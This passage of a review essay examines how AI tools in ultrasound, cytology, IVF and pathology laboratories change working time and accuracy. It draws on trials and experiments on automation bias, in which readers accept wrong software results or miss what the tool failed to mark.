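| 60% need correction | 10 s | 40 s | 60 s | 110 s |
| 80% need correction | 10 s | 40 s | 80 s | 130 s |
| 20% need correction, but the reader only glances and notices half of them | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 30 s |

With these figures, the tool stops saving time once more than 70% of its results need correction. The bottom row has the shortest time in the table, but one result in ten reaches the report with an error that the reader should have corrected. A timing study can't show whether the time saved came from a good tool or from careless checking unless it also counts errors.

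### A working day in a Tokyo ultrasound laboratory

*Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers* (Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that timed whole working days instead of single measurements. The trial ran at Juntendo University Hospital from January to March 2024. Each morning a computer program assigned the sonographer in one of the laboratory's eight booths to work with or without a measurement tool from the Singapore company Us2.ai. Four sonographers examined 585 patients over 38 days.

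The booth handled only screening examinations, such as checks before surgery. On days with the tool, the sonographer recorded the images and sent them to a server. About two minutes later, the server returned measurements, with the outlines traced on the images. The sonographer checked the measurements, redid any that looked wrong and added a few that the tool did not cover. A cardiologist who did not know whether the tool had been used that day then finalised the report.

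| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 19 | 19 |
| Examinations | 268 | 317 |
| Average time per examination | 14.3 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
| Average examinations per day | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| Measurements per examination | 25 | 85 |
| Images that cardiologists rated excellent | 31% | 41% |
| Mental fatigue at the end of the day (higher is worse) | 4.7 | 4.1 |

Each examination became only 1.3 minutes (9%) shorter, although the same tool had cut analysis time by 70% in an earlier experiment. One reason is that the sonographer still has to position the patient and record the images, which takes up much of an examination. But this probably isn't the whole explanation. If the tool had cut measuring time by 70% in Tokyo and nothing else had changed, a saving of 1.3 minutes would mean that the 25 measurements had previously taken less than two minutes in total, or under five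 seconds each, which seems too quick.

More likely, the sonographers saved more than 1.3 minutes on their usual measurements and spent some of that time on other work. Software can produce 60 extra measurements almost instantly, but someone has to look at them, and at two seconds each that would take two minutes. Staff accepted the tool's values without significant change in more than 90% of cases for nearly every measurement. The main exception was the diameter of the left ventricle, which they accepted in 87% of cases when the chamber was full and 71% after it had contracted. The sonographers may also have taken more care over the images, since the cardiologists who rated them did not know on which days the tool had been used.

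The extra measurements might matter more than the time saved. They included the strain of the left ventricle, which the sonographers never measured on days without the tool. However, most of these patients had fairly normal hearts, and the trial did not test whether the additional results improved care. The extra measurements could also create work, because a normal range typically leaves out about 5% of healthy people. With 60 extra measurements, a healthy patient would have about three more results outside the normal range, which a doctor might want to investigate.

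Daily throughput rose by 18% with the tool, from 14.1 to 16.7 examinations, but shorter examinations explain only about half of the increase. Without the tool, examinations averaged 14.3 minutes each, or about 202 minutes per day. With the tool they averaged 13 minutes, so 15.5 would have fit in the same 202 minutes. The sonographers therefore spent about 15 minutes more per day on examinations when they had the tool, and less time between patients. Perhaps they were less tired and called the next patient sooner. Knowing that they were using the tool may also have made them work faster.

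Fatigue fell despite the higher workload, which is encouraging, but it was measured only by end-of-day questionnaires from four people. Their ratings of their own speed and the work's complexity did not differ significantly. M3AI, which distributes the software in Japan, supplied part of it free of charge. Two M3AI staff were co-authors, though an independent researcher monitored the study.

### Timing one step or the whole job

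The savings are much larger when only the analysis is timed. Heo, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, cite a fully automated system that cut analysis time from 490 seconds to 94, or by 81%. In *Deep learning assisted measurement of echocardiographic left heart parameters* (2023), ten expert readers measured 12 heart examinations by hand and with a tool. Their analysis took 43% less time with the tool, including the time they spent reviewing its results and revising them where necessary.

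The effect on the whole job depends on how much of it the tool speeds up:

overall saving = share of the job that the tool speeds up × saving on that part

An 81% cut in analysis time shortens the whole examination by 27% if analysis takes a third of it, but by only 8% if analysis takes a tenth.

The time saved can vary widely even with the same tool. *Seven Minutes Saved per Study*, an abstract on Us2.ai's own website, describes 100 outpatients at a Toronto heart clinic. Preparing the preliminary report took an average of 6.9 minutes less with the tool, five times the saving per examination in Tokyo. The Toronto figure covers only the reporting step, and the routine examinations there may have needed more measurements than the screening examinations in Tokyo.

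Tools can also speed up the scan itself. In a study of 35 volunteers that Heo and colleagues summarise, software recognised each view and helped to place the measurements. Active scanning time fell from 18 to 13.4 minutes, and keystrokes from 503 to 231. The volunteers were healthy and one author had ties to the vendor, so the saving may be smaller in ordinary patients. An American trial that compared AI with sonographers also found that AI saved time for sonographers and cardiologists.

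A small study of endometrial cytology, in which readers look for cancer cells from the lining of the womb, illustrates that a short reading time is little evidence of a good reading. *An integrated system from microscopy to AI for real-time object detection* (Terasaki, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera fitted to an ordinary microscope in Japan. As the reader moved the slide, software drew boxes around suspicious clusters of cells on a screen. Three pathologists and four medical students read the same 20 slides without the tool and, two weeks later, with it.

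The median time for the set fell from 4,458 seconds to 2,460 with the tool, or from about 223 seconds per slide to 123. All seven readers became faster, but average accuracy hardly changed, at 74% without the tool and 75% with it. The specialist in gynaecological pathology went from 80% to 75%, a difference of one slide, and one student with little training fell from 75% to 60%. Terasaki and colleagues did no statistical tests because the study was so small. The readers had also seen the slides once before using the tool, so familiarity may explain some of the saving.

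The software working alone was right on 17 of the 20 slides, but it needed a four-minute scan of each one. The total of 4,800 seconds was longer than the median reader took without help. The assisted readers all averaged less than four minutes per slide, so they apparently relied on the boxes they happened to see and not on the full scan the researchers had tested.

### Choosing an embryo in 21 seconds

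One of the largest time savings found in a clinical trial was in fertility laboratories. By the fifth day after fertilisation, a patient may have several usable embryos, and an embryologist chooses one to transfer to the womb, usually by grading their appearance by eye. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with iDAScore, a deep-learning score that uses time-lapse images of the growing embryo to estimate its chance of producing a pregnancy.

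From January 2020 to September 2022, 14 clinics in Australia and Europe randomised 1,066 women to have their embryo chosen by manual grading or by the highest AI score. In a separate timing exercise with embryos from 38 patients, choosing an embryo from a patient's whole set took an average of 208 seconds by manual grading and 21 seconds with the score, a saving of about three minutes per patient. A clinic that treats 1,000 patients a year would save about 52 hours.

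| | Manual grading | Deep-learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 533 | 533 |
| Clinical pregnancies | 257 (48.2%) | 248 (46.5%) |
| Live births | 232 (43.5%) | 212 (39.8%) |

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the pregnancy rate with the score was no more than five percentage points below the rate with manual grading, a margin chosen in advance. The observed rate was 1.7 points lower with the score, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.7 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Because a loss of more than five points remained possible, the trial did not show non-inferiority, but it did not show that the score was worse either. The researchers had planned for a pregnancy rate of about 35%, and the actual rate was higher, which made the result less precise. They estimate that a conclusive trial would need about 7,800 patients.

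The time was only 21 seconds partly because nobody checked the score, so the terms for checking and correction in the time model are both zero. An embryologist who compared the chosen embryo with the others before accepting it would use up some of the three minutes saved. The trial saved no grading time, because embryologists had to grade every patient's embryos before they learned which method to use. Vitrolife funded the trial and makes the incubators used in it, and Vitrolife employees helped design the trial and write the report.

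*Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, a recent review, still treats this trial as the strongest evidence on deep-learning embryo selection. It argues that the time saved may justify using the score even without more pregnancies, but it overstates the saving by giving the two times per embryo instead of per patient. It argues more convincingly that a poor ranking may delay a birth without preventing it, because many patients eventually have all their usable embryos transferred. Even so, a delay that means going through another transfer is a substantial burden on the patient, and saving three minutes of an embryologist's time is a small benefit by comparison.

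### Cervical screening: looking at less of the slide

A tool saves more time if the reader can skip most of the sample. Cervical screening laboratories have worked this way since the 2000s, using imaging systems that predate deep learning. A screener, the technologist who first reads the slide, traditionally searches all of it for abnormal cells. The ThinPrep Imaging System scans the slide first and picks 22 fields of view using features such as the size and darkness of the cell nuclei. A motorised microscope then shows the screener each field. The screener can report the slide as negative if all 22 fields look normal, but searches the whole slide if any looks abnormal.

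A competing system, FocalPoint, picks ten fields. It also ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells, and labels up to a quarter of them as needing "no further review". Those cases can skip human reading entirely, whereas ThinPrep only selects fields within each case.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested both systems on screening samples from Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. Of 72,837 samples, 48,271 had both a manual and an assisted reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women. They also timed the screeners with stopwatches and separately collected daily records of the screeners' work.

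| | FocalPoint samples, manual | FocalPoint samples, assisted | ThinPrep samples, manual | ThinPrep samples, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, by stopwatch | 5.3 min | 1.6 min | 5.4 min | 1.3 min |
| First reading, from daily records | 6.4 min | 3.0 min | 7.0 min | 3.2 min |
| All staff time per slide, from daily records | 8.8 min | 4.4 min | 9.6 min | 5.4 min |
| Slides per screener per day | 42 | 75 | 40 | 66 |

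Assisted reading was three to four times as fast when timed with a stopwatch, but screeners read only 60% to 80% more slides over a working day. The daily records include pauses and interruptions that the stopwatch timings leave out. The imaging systems also did not shorten screeners' other duties, such as taking a quick second look at negative slides. As in Tokyo, the time saved on one step was an unreliable guide to the change in daily output because so much of the day was spent on other work.

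Assisted reading was faster but less sensitive. Doctors eventually found CIN2 or worse, precancerous changes serious enough to treat, in 707 women whose samples had both readings. Manual reading detected 83 of these cases that assisted reading missed, and assisted reading detected 31 that manual reading missed. Overall, assisted reading detected 8% fewer cases than manual reading.

When reviewers re-examined 61 cases that assisted readers had missed, the abnormal cells were visible in the selected fields in 46, so the machine's choice of fields did not cause most of these misses. Some of these cells lay at the edge of a field, and a screener moving across the whole slide would have seen them again in the next view. Isolated fields also make it harder to compare a doubtful cell with its surroundings.

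Assisted reading took less staff time, but the cost for each woman found with CIN2 or worse was £2,892, compared with £2,838 for manual reading, because the systems were expensive and found fewer cases. Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting them for routine assisted reading. All five screeners who answered a survey found the work more monotonous than manual reading.

FocalPoint's "no further review" option did better. It covered 22% of slides but only 3.1% of the cases of CIN2 or worse, and the researchers calculated that it would save money even after equipment costs. The safest saving in the trial therefore came from skipping human review of whole slides, although the laboratory would normally miss the few cases among them.

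Newer systems may save more time, but the evidence is still thin. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, one pathologist averaged 137 seconds per slide with a microscope and 44 with an AI system called AICyte. Two colleagues averaged 43 and 40 seconds with AICyte. Murphy and Lemeshev compared the ThinPrep system with Genius, a newer digital system from the same company, and attributed much of the time saved to moving fewer glass slides around. The ThinPrep workflow needed more than five hours of hands-on work at fixed times of the day. Digital screening can therefore save time even if the reviewer reads slides no faster.

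Whether such savings matter financially also depends on how a country screens. The Dutch programme first tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancers, and then uses cytology to decide which HPV-positive women need further examination. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024) modelled 198 versions of computer-assisted reading in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology*, with different detection rates and savings per test. A laboratory that reads only HPV-positive samples has fewer slides to spread the cost of a machine over, and probably fewer normal slides to skip.

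### What happened when screeners sped up

A laboratory that adopts a faster tool can raise its daily target. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested the effect of a higher workload at a laboratory in Indianapolis. Three screeners read 9,667 slides with the ThinPrep system over eight weeks. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, and then tried to go about 15% faster still for the last two.

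| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides that the screener searched in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in false negatives could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the fall in abnormal reports was statistically significant. The counts for the individual screeners give a final rate of 8.6%, not 8.3%, which makes the fall slightly smaller. Each phase used different slides, so a change in the patients might also have contributed.

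Interviews with the screeners suggest that speed was the more likely cause. They said they had stopped looking beyond the 22 fields and had ignored subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full search. Two used timers to keep up their pace. The screeners had no fixed quota, yet they felt guilty about the quality of their work and did not think they could keep up the speed. Elsheikh describes a similar experiment with FocalPoint, in which detection also worsened as the workload rose above 100 slides a day.

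US rules at the time allowed up to 200 slides a day with the ThinPrep system, twice the limit for manual reading. The data behind the 200-slide limit included a screener credited with an average of 230 slides a day. This person actually screened about 130 slides in 4.5 hours a day, and the higher figure assumed the same speed for eight hours. Extrapolating from a short session doesn't account for fatigue, one of the main reasons for limiting the workload.

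### Blood films and culture plates

Automated blood-film readers save technologists time by finding the cells. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) describes the CellaVision DM96, which photographs individual white blood cells and sorts them into 17 types. The technologist no longer has to search the film, but still has to confirm the type of each cell.

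That judgement can be quick. Three experts who sorted such images into normal cells and blasts, the immature cells found in acute leukaemia, took a median of about one second per image, although a few images took them nearly five. At a second or more each, 100 cells would take at least a minute and a half. A technologist who glances at a whole row of similar cells can go faster, but with a greater risk of missing one that differs.

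Trueblood and colleagues gave 19 pathologists and 37 students either five seconds or one second to classify each cell. Under the shorter limit, both groups gathered less information before they answered. Pathologists were generally better at telling the cells apart, but their training did not stop them from becoming less cautious. This suggests that a laboratory can't rely on expertise to protect accuracy if it sets the pace too high. The experiment did not measure how much time the machine saves.

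For culture plates, on which microbes from a patient's sample grow into visible colonies, the obvious way to save time is to set aside plates with no growth. But the share of plates removed can overstate the share of time saved, because empty plates are quick to read. Suppose that 60 of 100 plates show no growth and take 10 seconds each, while the other 40 take 60 seconds each. Reading all 100 takes 3,000 seconds. Removing the empty plates cuts the number of plates by 60% but saves only 600 seconds, or 20% of the time.

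The calculation differs when a normal sample takes as long to read as an abnormal one. A cervical screener has to search a normal slide thoroughly before calling it negative, so removing it saves a full reading. This is one reason for the interest in selective review of cervical slides. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, from 2020, reports that cytologists agreed with more than 99% of an AI system's normal classifications in a programme of 0.7 million women. That suggests a large potential saving, but most women screened are normal anyway, and even a 0.5% error rate would mean 500 missed abnormalities in every 100,000 slides that nobody read.

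### Moving work to less specialised staff

A laboratory can also reduce the demand on its pathologists by giving some of their work to other staff. Aneiros-Fernández, Montero Pavón and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid and Efficient Screening of Helicobacter pylori in Gastric Samples*, tested this with a tool that looks for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers and raises the risk of cancer. A reader may have to search a large area of tissue at high magnification to find the tiny bacteria. The tool draws a black box around each place it detects them.

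Five people in Spain each read 60 whole-slide images without the tool, then read the same images with it 60 days later. A pathologist with more than 35 years' experience set the reference standard. Two of the readers, a pathology technician and a biotechnologist, had prepared by studying 100 positive and 100 negative samples.

| Reader | Time per slide, no tool | Time per slide, with tool | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, with tool |
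|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 72 s | 8.5 s | 98.3% | 100% |
| Pathologist 2 | 68 s | 8.1 s | 98.3% | 100% |
| Pathologist in training | 98 s | 9.8 s | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Technician | 118 s | 10.5 s | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Biotechnologist | 124 s | 10.2 s | 94.2% | 98.3% |

With the tool, the technician and the biotechnologist were as accurate as the pathologists had been without it, and about seven times as fast. But each reader saw only 60 slides, so a gain from 98.3% to 100% is a single slide. The biotechnologist's reported 94.2% can't be right, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of slides out of 60. Everyone read without the tool first, which gave them practice before the assisted round. Some authors work for Cells IA Technologies, a company involved in the project.

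Nobody can search a whole slide at high magnification in eight to ten seconds, so the readers must have looked mainly at the boxes. They were free to examine the whole slide, but in practice they did selective review. This worked well on these images, half of which were positive. In a clinic with few infected patients, most slides would have no bacteria to box, and the reader would have to decide how long to search when the tool found nothing.

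How much time the laboratory saves depends on whether the pathologist also uses the tool. If a technician reads 60 slides with the tool and a pathologist then rereads them all with it, the two spend about 19 minutes in total, compared with 72 minutes for a pathologist working alone. If the pathologist rereads them without the tool, the total rises to about 82 minutes and the laboratory saves no time. These timings exclude scanning the slides, which would be extra work for a laboratory that still uses microscopes.

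Training probably matters as much as the tool. In the endometrial cytology study, the two students who had trained in cytology and AI each improved from 80% to 85% with the tool, whereas the two with minimal training stayed the same or got worse. All four became faster, so a laboratory that measured only time would have missed this difference.

### When a tool saves nothing or adds work

Some tools need so much input that they save no time. KIDScore, an older method for ranking embryos, automates the final calculation but relies on an embryologist for the slowest part of the task, marking stages of development in the time-lapse images. Illingworth and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which KIDScore neither improved pregnancy rates nor made the work noticeably more efficient. Their own tool needed no such marks, which largely explains its time of 21 seconds.

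The same product can also save a great deal of time in one laboratory and none in another. Elsheikh and colleagues found that earlier reports on the ThinPrep system ranged from no appreciable change in speed to very large gains. Most of the studies in which the system significantly improved detection reported only modest productivity gains. They reason that the system finds small, sparse abnormal cells well, but the screener needs time to interpret them and search the rest of the slide. A laboratory that wants the extra detection may have to give up much of the extra speed.

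Second reading nearly always lengthens the first reader's work, because it adds steps to a full manual reading:

second-read time = manual time + checking + (share of disagreements × time to settle each)

If the manual reading takes 120 seconds, checking the tool's result takes 10, and a fifth of cases need another 100 seconds to settle, the average case takes 150 seconds, 25% longer than the manual reading alone. The extra time may be worthwhile if the check catches serious errors. The tool can still save time overall if it replaces a second pathologist, but a hospital that had only one reader before will need more staff time.

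Waiting for results can also cancel the time saved. The Tokyo server took two minutes to return its results, longer than the 1.3 minutes saved per examination, so a sonographer who sat and waited would probably have finished later than one who measured by hand. To keep the saving, sonographers need other useful work during the wait, such as taking the measurements that the tool doesn't cover. Faster reading may also make no difference to the patient when another step limits the pace, as team meetings probably did at one Articulate Pro hospital.

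A tool can save time and still cost more than that time is worth. Suppose a licence costs £20,000 a year, staff time costs £40 an hour and the tool saves 50 seconds per case, as in the better example at the start of this section. The laboratory would save about 56 pence per case and need 36,000 cases a year to break even. If 60% of results needed correction, the saving would fall to 10 seconds per case and the laboratory would need 180,000 cases a year.

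## Whether readers catch the software's mistakes

A reader who signs off a tool's results can accept a wrong result (an error of commission) or miss something the tool failed to mark (an error of omission). Researchers call either error automation bias if it happened because the reader relied on the tool, but not if the reader would have made the same mistake alone.

How a laboratory arranges the work affects which error is more likely. Commission is the main danger in review and accept, and omission is the main danger in selective review. Both are risks in a concurrent read. In a second read, the tool can do harm only if its output leads the reader to change a correct result or drop a justified suspicion.

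### Accepting a wrong result

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) measured pathologists' performance separately for cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong. The study asked 11 pathologists to distinguish the two most common cancers that start in the liver. Each pathologist read each of 80 slides twice, once with the tool and once without, at least two weeks apart. In the assisted readings, they looked at the slide, uploaded a patch of tumour, and received a probability for each diagnosis with a heat map of the areas it was based on.

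On the hardest tumours, those of grade 3, the pathologists were right 76% of the time without the tool. With it, they were right 95% of the time when its prediction was correct and 31% when it was wrong. Overall, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The pathologists made 790 correct diagnoses out of 880 without the tool and 804 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The fall from 76% to 31% somewhat overstates the harm, because the 76% covers all grade 3 tumours and the model probably failed on the most confusing ones. A fairer comparison looks only at slides the model got wrong, and compares the same pathologists with and without it. With the model, their odds of a correct diagnosis were about a quarter of what they were without it (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.51). A pathologist who would otherwise be right 76% of the time would then be right about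 44% of the time, which is still a large effect.

Newer software makes fewer mistakes, but readers don't seem much better at catching them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists in Guangzhou read 658 cases with and without a model. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the model. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis was the same wrong one.

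In 81 of the 93 wrong diagnoses, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so automation bias explains only the other 12, where the pathologist had been right without it. But because of those 81, at most 39 of the 120 readings can have been correct without the model. The pathologists therefore abandoned at least 30% (12 of 39) of the correct diagnoses that the model contradicted. These figures probably rest on 15 cases, each read by eight people.

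Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, examined the most dangerous mistakes one by one. Eight readers in France, from recently qualified pathologists to head and neck specialists, graded 115 biopsies of the larynx as normal, low- or high-grade dysplasia (both precancerous), or invasive cancer. They missed cancer in about 35 of 312 readings with the AI tool, compared with 54 without it.

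The tool missed six of the 39 cancers. Eight readers saw each of these six slides, and they also missed the cancer in 19 of the 48 readings. In five of the 19, the reader had correctly diagnosed cancer without the tool. Two of the less experienced readers accepted that a cancer was low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. The two specialists who were misled called it high-grade dysplasia, a less serious mistake. It is plausible that less experienced readers are misled into more serious mistakes, but this evidence comes from only four people and five readings. In most of the other missed cancers, the tool had correctly identified the cancer and the reader had downgraded it.

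The best-known figures come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion while viewing a suggestion from a simulated AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table lists the results, as reported by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, alongside those from pathology. The last two figures for lung and larynx come from the published counts.

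| Readers' accuracy | Without the tool, all cases | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of liver cancer, grade 3 | 76% | 95% | 31% |
| Type of liver cancer, grades 1 and 2 | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Lung pathology, four tasks | 83% | 93% | 22% |
| Recognising cancer of the larynx | 83% | 94% | 60% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | – | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | – | 82% | 46% |

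The mammography experiment shows that even very experienced readers can be misled, but the advice they received had an error rate of 30%, far above that of tools in clinical use, and their answers had no consequences. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Missing what the tool missed

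There is less evidence on whether readers catch what the software misses. In a study that Sánchez summarises, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks while a camera tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The comparison is fair because both figures refer to the same cancers, but the researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors.

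The experiment closest to laboratory counting used animal slides. In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020) asked ten experts to mark cells in images, first from scratch and then, at least two weeks later, by correcting marks already on the screen. The experts knew that a computer had supplied the marks, but not that the researchers had planted errors by deleting some correct marks and adding or changing others.

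| Planted error | Experts who corrected it | Experts who got the same cell right unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing tumour cell left unmarked, easy to spot | 41% | 66% |
| Dividing tumour cell left unmarked, hard to spot | 18% | 26% |
| Other cell marked as dividing, easy to reject | 29% | 86% |
| Other cell marked as dividing, hard to reject | 16% | 74% |
| Horse lung cell left unmarked | 78% | 84% |
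| Horse lung cell marked as the wrong type | 78% | 86% |

With dividing cells, the experts made both kinds of error, but accepting false marks was a much worse problem. Without marks, they would have correctly ignored 86% of the easy false cells, but when those cells were already marked, they removed only 29% of the marks. The planted errors did much less damage in the horse samples, which are used to diagnose asthma and have five cell types that are easy to tell apart.

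The experts' agreement with the reference standard still improved when they had the marks, and the time per tumour image fell from 338 seconds to 111. But apart from the planted errors, the marks were identical to the reference standard, so an expert who accepted every mark would also have scored well. A laboratory that tested its tool this way could record better accuracy and faster work even if its readers hardly checked the marks.

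### Why some mistakes are hard to see

Readers can rarely tell from a percentage alone that it is wrong, and checking it properly means counting the nuclei again. At one second per nucleus, recounting 400 nuclei takes nearly seven minutes, and readers who have that much time need the software less.

The cases that the software gets wrong also tend to be hard for people, so a human check is weakest where a laboratory most needs it. In the study by Guo and colleagues, pathologists working alone were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least two thirds of those where the model was wrong. The six cancers that the French tool missed included some in tissue that was crushed or cut at an awkward angle, and one hidden under a normal surface.

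A wrong result is especially convincing if it is close to the reader's own wrong estimate. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied this form of confirmation bias in the tumour cell experiment described earlier. In 78 readings, the tool and the reader had erred in the same direction and were within 15 points of each other. The study compared these with 139 readings in which the two were further apart. All the final answers in both groups were wrong by more than five points.

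When the tool's figure and the reader's own estimate were close, the tool's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the reader's estimate 0.25. When they were far apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Readers were also more confident when the two were close, at 3.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.2. The weights are less certain than they look, because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers a reader followed. The researchers also selected readings partly by the final answer, which may have produced some of the difference in weights. The difference in confidence is easier to believe, and it matters because a confident reader has little reason to count again or ask a colleague.

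Errors are also rare in good software. At the rate in the lung study, about one result in 44 would be wrong, and any error the reader missed would look like further evidence that the tool is reliable. This probably makes readers less watchful, but most of these experiments can't show it because they included far more errors than a working laboratory would see.

Evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the tumour cell experiment, a ten-second countdown made the harmful changes larger but no more frequent. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) points out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than a countdown on each image. The cervical screeners who sped up and reported fewer abnormal slides were under pressure closer to that of a real laboratory.

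Experience helps readers catch the software's mistakes, but not reliably. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. For those scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that people who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the tool. But in the liver study, wrong predictions reduced accuracy at every level of experience, including among specialists.

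### From these experiments to laboratory work

Only the tumour cell and veterinary experiments tested counts or percentages, the kind of output most measurement tools produce. The others asked readers to choose a diagnosis or find a lesion. None of them tested a technologist with a blood film or culture plate, or an embryologist grading embryos. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, says that nobody has yet exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions during live heart ultrasound.

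People often follow a wrong suggestion in so many settings that they very probably do so in these laboratories too, but the size of the effect cannot be carried over from one setting to another. The liver pathologists had no patient history and could not order immunohistochemistry, both of which would have helped them catch mistakes. On the other hand, a technologist at the end of a long shift may check less carefully than a volunteer in a study. The veterinary results suggest that it matters a great deal how distinctive the cells are. Readers catch a wrongly labelled cell of a distinctive type fairly easily, but they will probably leave a borderline cell as the tool marked it.

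### Possible remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is a second read, in which readers record their own result before they see the tool's. The veterinary X-ray comparison supports this in part, since the second readers agreed with the software less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Looking first without recording a result may not be enough, because the prediction still swayed the liver pathologists, who had examined each slide before seeing it. Recording first also does not help when the reader and the tool make the same mistake.

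It also eliminates the whole time saving. A compromise is to use review and accept for most cases and second reads for a random tenth. With the timings in the earlier example, that raises the average from 70 seconds per measurement to 78. The second reads would reveal a tool that had started to read consistently high or low, though they would not directly catch errors in the other nine tenths.

Readers cannot properly check a score unless the tool also shows them the cells it counted, but there is little evidence that showing the cells prevents automation bias. Readers in the tumour cell experiment could display every detected cell and still abandoned correct estimates, though the study had no comparison group without the display. The veterinary experts left false marks in place while looking directly at them. Heat maps did not protect the liver pathologists either, and Sánchez warns that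 a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping people tell correct results from wrong ones.

A more targeted check might work better, in which the reader counts only the nuclei the software left unmarked, by colour. The tool in the earlier example detects 95% of stained nuclei and 80% of unstained ones. In a field of 100 tumour nuclei, 18 of them stained, it would miss about 16 unstained nuclei and only one stained one. A reader doing this count would see the imbalance in perhaps a minute. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers would do this consistently.

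Flagging uncertain cases directs readers' attention to likely errors, provided that the software's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. The French tool gave a low confidence score to all six cancers that it missed, but a high score to two of the three precancerous biopsies that it wrongly called cancer. The less experienced readers also ignored the warnings, despite a written guide and a video tutorial. Where confidence was low, agreement with the experts was almost the same with the tool as without it (weighted kappa 0.53 and 0.52).

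Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggested a pop-up alert but did not test one. A stronger rule would withhold the tool's result in flagged cases and make the reader measure by hand. If the tool flagged a fifth of cases, the average time in the example would rise from 70 to 80 seconds, or more if the flagged cases were unusually difficult. But a confidence score won't catch every type of error, because it may not reflect nuclei that the tool failed to detect.

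A laboratory could measure how often its readers catch errors by planting known ones. Marzahl and colleagues showed that this is practical, at least in an experiment, and that the results can be sobering. It is unknown whether planting errors also makes readers more careful. Frequent errors alone don't seem to, since the radiologists kept following suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time. Prompt feedback on each planted error might help, but that also needs testing.

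Adding one planted case, which contains a deliberate error, for every 50 real ones increases reading work by only 2%, though staff must also prepare the case and make sure it never reaches a patient's record. Collecting enough planted cases is slow, because a laboratory needs roughly 100 of them to estimate a catch rate to within about ten percentage points. At one per 50, that takes 5,000 real cases.

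Training is the most commonly recommended remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a chatbot still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The course also covered AI in general. Training on one tool's known failures, such as errors on crushed tissue or faded stains, would be shorter and might work better, but is untested.

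A 20-hour course takes as much time as the tool in the example saves on 1,440 measurements. Training could also do more harm than good if it made readers reject the tool's results more often in general. In the lung study, pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis in more than 300 readings where the model had been right, compared with 93 where they made the same mistake as the model.

### Skills that readers stop practising

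All of these checks depend on a reader who can still make the measurement without the tool. If the tool does nearly all the counting, experienced readers may lose that skill and new ones may never learn it.

The only direct evidence Sánchez's search found comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel on live video. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths. Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

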